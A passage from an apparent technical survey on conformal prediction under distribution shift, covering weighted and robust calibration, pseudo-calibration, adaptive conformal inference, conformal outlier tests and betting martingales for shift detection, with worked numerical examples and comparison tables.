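In tests on four public datasets with artificial shifts, the uncorrected weighted regions missed the 90% target for 47% to 53% of calibration sets. The tighter of two corrected versions missed it for at most 0.3% of calibration sets, below the allowed 5%, but its regions were 6% to 78% wider. The largest increases in width came with density ratios of up to 44 or 58 and with a small calibration set of 500 cases.

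An older alternative is to keep each calibration case with probability $w(X_i)/B$, where $B$ is the largest ratio. The forecaster would keep all 100 unsettled days and about 100 of the 900 settled ones, then treat these 200 days as an ordinary sample from the stormy season. This discards 80% of the data, and two people with the same data can get different intervals because the selection is random. But it allows an exact calculation where Pournaderi's correction uses a general inequality, and it often gave narrower regions for small calibration sets when the largest weights were capped.

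Errors in the estimated ratios affect coverage only if they are related to the scores. In one of Pournaderi's experiments, a kernel density estimate with five inputs implied a distribution that differed from the true one by 0.19 in total variation distance, but coverage changed by only about 0.003. The same estimate was useless for the corrected version. The largest estimated ratio was about 36, while the true value was 4.07, so the correction exceeded the tolerated error rate and the region included every outcome.

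### When the frequencies of the labels change

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the input. If 5% of a doctor's patients have flu in summer and 20% in winter, a flu case from the summer calibration set gets a weight of 4 and any other case 0.84. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) extended weighted conformal prediction to this setting. The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the method computes a separate cut-off for each candidate label, using the weight the patient would have under that label. These weights are much easier to estimate than an input density ratio, because each label needs only one number. For example, if a classifier flags 80% of flu patients and 10% of others, and it flags 24% of the winter patients, the share $\pi$ with flu must satisfy $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.24$, which gives 20%. Calibrating each label separately, as Vovk did for spam, doesn't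 require estimating the weights, because the scores within each label have the same distribution as before. Both methods fail if flu patients develop different symptoms or a new disease appears.

### Preparing for a range of shifts

A user who can't say how the data will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much it will change. The region then has to reach its target coverage for every distribution within that distance of the calibration distribution. The simplest version uses total variation distance, because coverage falls by at most this distance. If the user assumes it is no more than $\rho$, calibrating at level $1-\alpha+\rho$ is enough. For the stormy season $\rho$ is 0.4, which puts the required level above 100%, so only an infinite interval is guaranteed to reach the target.

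Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, a family of measures that depend on the density ratio. One member is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the calibration distribution. If it is at most $\rho$, a region that covered a share $\beta$ of the old cases covers at least

$$\beta - \sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

of the new ones. The stormy season has a divergence of 1.78, so a worst-case coverage of 90% requires $\beta = 0.995$. The table compares this with the other options, for a very large calibration set unless stated otherwise.

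| Method | What the forecaster must know | Interval | Coverage in the stormy season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | nothing | ±2.02° | 67% |
| Weighted | density ratio | ±5.13° | 90% |
| Weighted and corrected, 1,000 days | density ratio | ±6.75° | 95% |
| Separate cut-offs | kind of day | ±1.645° or ±6.58° | 90% |
| Worst case, chi-squared | divergence of at most 1.78 | ±7.81° | 97% |
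| Worst case, total variation | distance of at most 0.4 | infinite | 100% |

The chi-squared interval is about 50% wider than the weighted one because it also protects against shifts that didn't happen. Like weighting, it can't handle inputs that had zero probability before the shift, since their density ratio is infinite.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for such inputs. Their neighbourhood has two parameters. Every score may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and on top of this a share $\rho$ of the cases may change in any way at all. The first allowance suits slightly noisier sensors, and the second a few wrong labels or entirely new situations. They prove that the worst-case cut-off is

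$$Q(1-\alpha+\rho) + \varepsilon$$

where $Q$ gives the quantiles of the calibration scores. A small further increase in the level accounts for the finite calibration set.

Suppose the standard deviation of the earlier forecaster's errors doubles from 2 to 4 degrees. Each error then grows by an amount equal to its original size. Since 95% of the original errors were below 3.92 degrees, $\varepsilon = 3.92$ and $\rho = 0.05$ describe the shift. The 95% quantile of the original errors is also 3.92, so the interval is ±(3.92 + 3.92) = ±7.84 degrees, which covers 95% of days. An interval of ±6.58 degrees would have been enough for 90%.

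If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the method reduces to the total variation version. If $\rho$ is zero, it uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two corrections as raising the quantile's level and adding to its value. Raising the level can overshoot when there are few calibration scores in the tail, because the next score up may be much larger. Adding a well-chosen amount may avoid this, but the amount needed for a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

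The main weakness of all these methods is that the user has to supply the radius, and calibration data contain no information about the size of a future shift. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs after adding noise to the pixels and changing up to 5% of the labels. They set $\rho$ to the share of changed labels, which they knew. For $\varepsilon$, the theory required a limit on how fast the score can change with the image. That limit was too loose, so they set $\varepsilon$ to twice the noise level, which kept coverage above the target in every test.

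Aolaritei and colleagues also tested photographs from wildlife cameras, with new camera locations as a real shift. They didn't know $\varepsilon$ or $\rho$ for this shift, so they tried a range of values and measured coverage on the new photographs. The best pairs reached 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible labels per region. But identifying those pairs required the true labels of the new photographs, and anyone who has such labels can recalibrate with them instead. The experiment shows that suitable parameters exist for this shift, but not how to find them without those labels. Aolaritei and colleagues call for automated ways to estimate the parameters.

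### Unlabelled data from the new setting

In a new setting, inputs are often plentiful long before labels are. These inputs can reveal a covariate shift, but they can't guarantee coverage without a further assumption, because two settings can have identical inputs and different outcomes.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) considers a classifier whose input images have changed in appearance, for example because of a noisier camera. The label frequencies stay the same, and the images of each class move by a limited distance. Density-ratio weights aren't generally enough to restore coverage here, because $p(y \mid x)$ may change as well.

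The simplest form of pseudo-calibration treats the classifier's prediction for each new image as its true label and calibrates on those. The predicted label always has the lowest score, so the cut-off is too small. With the score used here, each region contains at most one label unless there is a tie, and coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

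$$1-\alpha-L-\kappa\rho$$

where $L$ is a loss between 0 and 1 that counts the classifier's errors and near-errors on the old data, $\rho$ limits how far the images have moved, and $\kappa$ how fast the classifier's scores can change. An inaccurate or very sensitive classifier therefore makes the bound useless.

The improved version replaces the prediction with a random label whenever the classifier is uncertain. Random labels tend to have high scores, which raises the cut-off. The method uses labelled data from the old setting to decide how uncertain the classifier must be before its prediction is replaced. Coverage is never lower than with the simple version, but it may still be below the target. The table gives coverage at a target of 80% for the mildest and strongest noise reported in detail, with the average number of labels per region in brackets.

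| Images | Old labelled data | Predictions as labels | With random labels | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, strong | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
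| CIFAR-100, strong | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

Using predictions as labels was often worse than not adapting. Random labels helped a great deal, but they made regions nearly three times as large as necessary on CIFAR-100 under mild noise and far too small on MNIST under strong noise. A user without labels can't tell which error has occurred. The last column also shows that once noise has destroyed most of the information in an image, a region has to contain half of the labels to reach the target coverage, whichever calibration method is used.

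*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) bounds the loss of coverage instead of guessing the labels. A classifier can compute a score for every possible label of a new image, and the true label's score must lie between the smallest and the largest. The smallest scores of all new images form one distribution, the largest form another, and the unknown distribution of true scores lies between the two. Correia and Louizos use the distances between these distributions and the calibration scores to derive a limit on the coverage gap averaged over all target levels from 0 to 1. They then search for weights on the calibration cases that minimize this limit.

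The bound tends to be loose when the classifier is confident. Suppose a classifier gives "ship" a probability of 97% and every other label at most 2%. If the score is one minus the label's probability, the true label's score is 0.03 if the classifier is right and at least 0.98 if it is wrong, and the bound has to allow for both. Correia and Louizos therefore also try a narrower range. One end uses labels drawn according to the classifier's own probabilities, as if those were correct, and the other uses labels drawn at random, as if the classifier's predictions carried no information. The true scores usually fell within this range, but this is not guaranteed, and it would fail for a classifier that is confidently wrong more often than chance. An average over all levels can also hide a larger gap at the 90% level that a user cares about.

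### Labels from the new setting

Calibrating on a small random sample of labelled new cases restores the original guarantee under any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the setting doesn't change again. Nine cases are enough for a finite 90% region, but coverage then varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 99 cases.

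The same labels can also be used to audit the old regions. If the regions still cover 90% of cases, 100 new cases should produce about ten misses, and 16 or more would occur only 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 82%, an auditor who raises the alarm at 16 misses will detect the drop about three times in four. An audit of this size is therefore good at finding large losses but unreliable for moderate ones. The sample also has to be random, because labels collected only for suspicious cases measure coverage only for those cases.

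When outcomes arrive continually, as they do for daily forecasts, one can adjust the regions after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$ and update it at every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the region missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005, so the rate is stable when there are nine successes for each miss.

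The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the region contains every outcome and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the region is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

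For a starting rate of 0.1, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the limit but makes the regions fluctuate more.

This statement concerns only the long-run average. A forecaster who gave an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would satisfy it. A milder version of this can happen in practice. Suppose the standard deviation of the temperature errors doubles from 2 to 4 degrees and the forecaster keeps using the old calibration scores. Covering 90% of days now requires an interval of ±6.58 degrees, which corresponds to a working rate of 0.001. At first the rate falls by only about 0.0016 a day on average, so coverage stays well below target for weeks. Later the rate can't settle at 0.001, because a single miss moves it by more than four times that amount. The forecaster ends up alternating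 between infinite intervals and ones that are somewhat too short. Adding scores from recent days to the calibration set largely avoids this problem, and giving them more weight, as Barber and colleagues do, speeds up the adjustment.

The method also depends on outcomes being known soon after each prediction. A weather forecaster can check a temperature forecast the next day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

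### Generative models as part of the repair

Generative models can supply some of what these methods lack, such as the density ratio, but they add errors of their own. One can estimate the ratio by fitting one model to the calibration inputs and another to the new inputs. On raw images, both models must be very accurate, because an error of 0.001 bits per dimension adds up to about 3 bits on a CIFAR-10 image and changes its weight by a factor of more than 8. Any errors the two models share cancel out, as they do when one subtracts a background model.

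Simple density models already perform poorly with a moderate number of features. In the molecule experiments, weights from kernel density estimates in 64 dimensions left an average coverage gap of 24 percentage points, the same as with no weights. Reducing the features to eight dimensions cut the gap to 14 points.

A generative model can also be used to measure how unusual an input is, so that more unusual inputs get larger prediction regions. Siahkali and colleagues compared their method with one that rescales the scores using a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it. At the 80% target, the autoencoder method was the only one without new labels to reach the target on every shift in their table. But its regions were very large. On mildly noisy digits, it covered 99.97% of cases with an average of 8.2 of the ten labels,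 where calibration with true labels needed 0.8. On CIFAR-10 images with strong noise, it covered 85% with 5.8 labels, close to the 5.1 that calibration with true labels needed for 80%. Reconstruction error seems to respond to noise whether or not the noise affects the classifier.

The most direct use of a generative model is to generate the missing calibration cases. A forecaster whose archive contains no storms could simulate some, run the forecasting model on them and calibrate on the resulting errors. The regions would then have guaranteed coverage for simulated storms, but coverage for real storms could be lower by as much as the total variation distance between the simulated and real score distributions. If the simulated errors had a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the real ones 4, that distance would be 0.14. A 90% interval calibrated on the simulated storms, ±4.93 degrees, would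 cover 78% of real storms, just above the lower bound of 76%. Calibrating at a higher level, as in the worst-case methods, would restore the lost coverage, but choosing that level requires knowing how far the simulated storms are from real ones.

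## Conformal tests for unfamiliar inputs

Before predicting, a user can also test whether an input looks as if it came from the calibration distribution. Conformal methods can do this with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The test uses only the input, so the user doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

### The conformal p-value

Choose a score $a(x)$ that is larger for more unusual inputs, such as the negative log-likelihood under a generative model, and compute it for $n$ calibration inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

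$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : a(X_i) \ge a(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A small p-value $p(x)$ means that few calibration inputs are at least as unusual as the new input $x$. The test flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, it flags $x$ when at most four calibration inputs are at least as unusual.

The proof that false alarms stay below $\alpha$ is the rank argument again. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The test flags it only if it is one of the $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ most unusual, where the brackets mean rounding down, so

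$$P\big(p(X_{n+1}) \le \alpha\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, so the limit still holds. With ten calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, so a test at the 5% level can never flag an input.

Like coverage, the false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. The rate for a single set follows a Beta distribution. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that its relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ for $n$ calibration inputs and a test at level $\alpha$, so strict tests need many calibration inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the actual rate of a 1% test typically differs from 1% by about a third. Bates and colleagues also derive larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. At the same sample size, their correction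 raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### Testing many inputs at once

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A test at the 5% level falsely flags about 495 of the other 9,900, so even if it catches all 100 unfamiliar scans, 83% of its flags are false alarms. The expected share of false alarms among the flags is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to limit this rate to a level $\alpha$. Given $m$ p-values, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

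The usual proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate assumes independent p-values, but here they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains few unusual inputs, every p-value tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two familiar inputs have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set, and that applying the same non-constant transformation to both leaves the correlation unchanged. They also prove that the p-values have a form of positive dependence under which the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets.

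The calibration set also has to be large enough to produce small enough p-values. With $\alpha = 0.1$, flagging 100 of the 10,000 scans requires p-values of at most 0.001, which are possible only with at least 999 calibration scans. Flagging just one scan would require at least 99,999 calibration scans.

Other procedures fail badly, including Fisher's test, which sums $-2\log p$ over a batch to check for unfamiliar inputs. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the small correlations between p-values make the variance of the sum about four times what it would be if the p-values were independent. The cut-off is then only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean instead of the intended 1.645, and the false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is above 70%. Bates and colleagues give a corrected cut-off.

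### A valid test with no power

These guarantees cover only familiar inputs. If the score were a random number, the test would flag 5% of inputs, whether familiar or unfamiliar. The same happens whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution of scores, because the p-value depends on the input only through its score.

Using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can be worse than guessing at random. Suppose we calibrate a flow trained on CIFAR-10 with held-out photographs and use the negative log-likelihood as the score. House numbers have higher likelihoods than most photographs, so most calibration photographs count as more unusual. For a large calibration set, the average p-value of unfamiliar inputs is one minus the AUROC, or about 0.92 here. Almost all house numbers therefore pass the test. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, since the test flags 5% of the photographs,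 mostly cluttered ones.

A two-sided score, like the typicality test's, catches many images of house numbers but misses unfamiliar data whose likelihoods match those of familiar data. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, the test used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100.

Other scores miss different kinds of unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the share of ten-image batches that each test flagged when the model was trained on pictures of clothing. The latent-distance test checks whether the noise computed from an image lies at the usual distance from the origin. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the batch with the training images themselves, not only with their likelihoods. False alarm rates were between 2% and 5%.

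| Model | Test | Digits (MNIST) | Letters (NotMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Two-sided likelihood | 100% | 69% |
| Glow | Latent distance | 0% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | Two-sided likelihood | 100% | 1% |
| PixelCNN | Maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 100% |

Someone with only pictures of clothing could check the false-alarm rate of all four tests but could not tell which of them fails to flag digits.

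### Betting against exchangeability

A camera lens that slowly gets dirty may never produce a single image unusual enough to flag. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes detecting unusual observations from detecting a change in the stream as a whole. Conformal test martingales detect the second by accumulating evidence over time.

In the original version, the p-value $p_t$ of each new case comes from its rank among all cases so far, including itself. Vovk proved that these p-values are independent if the data are exchangeable and there are no ties. The newest case's rank is independent of the order in which the earlier cases arrived, and the earlier p-values depend only on that order. Adding each case to the reference set avoids the correlation that a fixed calibration set creates.

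The monitor then places imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor that is large for small p-values but averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda p_t}{1-\lambda/2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a p-value near 0 raises the wealth by a third, one of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and one near 1 lowers it by a third. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. Under exchangeability the expected wealth never exceeds 1, even if the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, so the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 1/20. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

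The delay before an alarm depends on how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows. Suppose that after a change the p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the log-wealth then grows by about 0.15 per case, and reaching $\ln 20 \approx 3$ takes about 20 cases. But before the change it falls by about 0.019 per case, because losses reduce the logarithm more than equal gains raise it. After 1,000 ordinary cases it has fallen by about 19, so it must rise by about 22 to trigger the alarm, which takes almost 150 cases.

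The bet also has to be in the right direction. If less likely inputs get higher scores, house numbers arriving after a long run of photographs would at first have p-values near 0.92, and each would lower the wealth by about 28%. More flexible monitors learn the direction of the bet from past p-values, so their wealth could grow on these high values too.

### Faster monitors and their limits

Adding every case to the reference set makes a change harder to detect, because the new cases gradually enter the set and make later ones look normal. If the change happened before monitoring began, the stream is exchangeable and there is nothing to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated a change in label frequencies that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even when the change came after monitoring had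 started, the test detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

Recent monitors therefore keep the reference set fixed, which makes the p-values dependent again. In 2026, Shaer and colleagues addressed this by applying a penalty to every bet, proportional to the uncertainty about the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a bet gains on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.043.

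In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep the fee but divide the initial wealth among bettors who start at different times. A bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing by then. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this growth. In one experiment, 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs preceded heavily corrupted ones. The score was the entropy of a classifier's probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues.

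Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the fee with exact odds. The $n$ reference scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the next score falls into gap $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}$$

where $N_j$ counts the earlier monitored scores in that gap and $t$ is the number of the current case. Betting against these odds works even with tiny reference sets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with 20 reference images, the method detected 80% of changes within 28 images. The growing reference set needed 176, and the method of Shaer and colleagues didn't get there in 5,000.

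Even so, the changes a monitor can detect depend on its score and its bets. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, when the spread of the scores grew by half around the same centre, bets on whether scores had risen or fallen had almost no power. This was because the p-values moved towards 0 and 1 equally often. A bet on the p-values' distance from the middle detected the change almost every time. Splitting the initial wealth between the two kinds of bet covers both cases and at worst halves the final wealth. *Betting on Moments* (2026) similarly extends a standard monitor that detects only changes in the average p-value.

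A small reference set limits detection even if monitoring never ends. Endless monitoring would provide enough data to determine the new distribution completely, but the old one is still known only from $n$ reference cases. Kuang and Xia prove that if Gaussian scores shift by $\mu$ standard deviations, no monitor that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha = 0.05$ for every distribution can detect the change with probability above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - 1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For 20 reference cases and a shift of half a standard deviation, this upper bound is 72%.

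An alarm about the inputs also doesn't show that predictions have got worse, and concept shift may not raise one. If outcomes are available, one can monitor the nonconformity scores instead. *WATCH* (2025) combines density-ratio weights with a second martingale on the inputs alone, which helps distinguish concept shift from extreme covariate shift. Exchangeability has to hold before the change, whichever score the monitor uses. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that it may not hold for a forecasting model that keeps adapting during use. Overlapping forecasts have correlated errors (two weekly forecasts made a day apart share six days), so a monitor that uses these errors can raise false alarms too often.

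### Coverage after abstaining

A system can combine a test with prediction regions by abstaining when the test flags an input and outputting a region otherwise. The regions' coverage guarantee applies to all cases together, so it may not hold for the cases that remain after abstention. For example, if regions miss 10% of familiar cases and the test removes 5% of all familiar cases, the coverage of the rest can be anywhere from 89.5%, if the regions covered every removed case, to 94.7%, if they missed every one.

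Stronger selection can distort coverage more. If a forecaster uses the earlier temperature interval of ±2.82 degrees but publishes it only on unsettled days, when people care most, coverage is 52%. Abstaining on those days instead gives 99.5% coverage, with needlessly wide intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same problem in drug discovery, where researchers follow up only the candidates with the highest predicted effect.

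Their remedy is to calibrate only on cases that pass the same selection rule. If the rule doesn't depend on the order of the cases, the selected calibration cases and a selected new case are still exchangeable, so the rank argument applies. A conformal test at 5% with 99 calibration cases meets this condition, because it removes the five most unusual of all 100 inputs, including the new one. If the new input passes, those five are all calibration cases. We discard them and use the 86th smallest of the remaining 94 nonconformity scores as the cut-off, which gives coverage of 86/95, or 90.5%, for familiar inputs that pass.

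The guarantee still doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs that pass the test. Suppose 10% of the images a CIFAR-10 classifier receives are house numbers, and every prediction region for them is wrong. Suppose also that recalibrated regions cover 90% of the photographs that pass. The table gives the overall coverage for all images that pass, using tests that flag 5% of photographs.

| Test | House numbers flagged | Coverage of remaining images |
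|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.0% |
| Low likelihood | about 0% | 80.6% |
| Random | 5% | 81.0% |
| Moderate detector | 50% | 85.0% |
| Good detector | 90% | 89.0% |

Abstaining on low likelihood makes coverage slightly worse than never abstaining, because it removes photographs and keeps the house numbers.

With some labels from the new setting, a method can look for likely errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses half of a small labelled sample to train an audit model that estimates the probability $\hat r(x)$ that the old classifier's top label is right. When there are two possible labels, the method gives the top label the probability $\hat r(x)$ and the other label $1-\hat r(x)$, then calibrates on the other half of the sample. Where the old classifier tends to fail,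 the prediction region can include the other label, so the user gets a less precise answer instead of none. Marginal coverage holds however poor the audit model is, but better coverage of the difficult cases depends on how well it predicts the classifier's errors.
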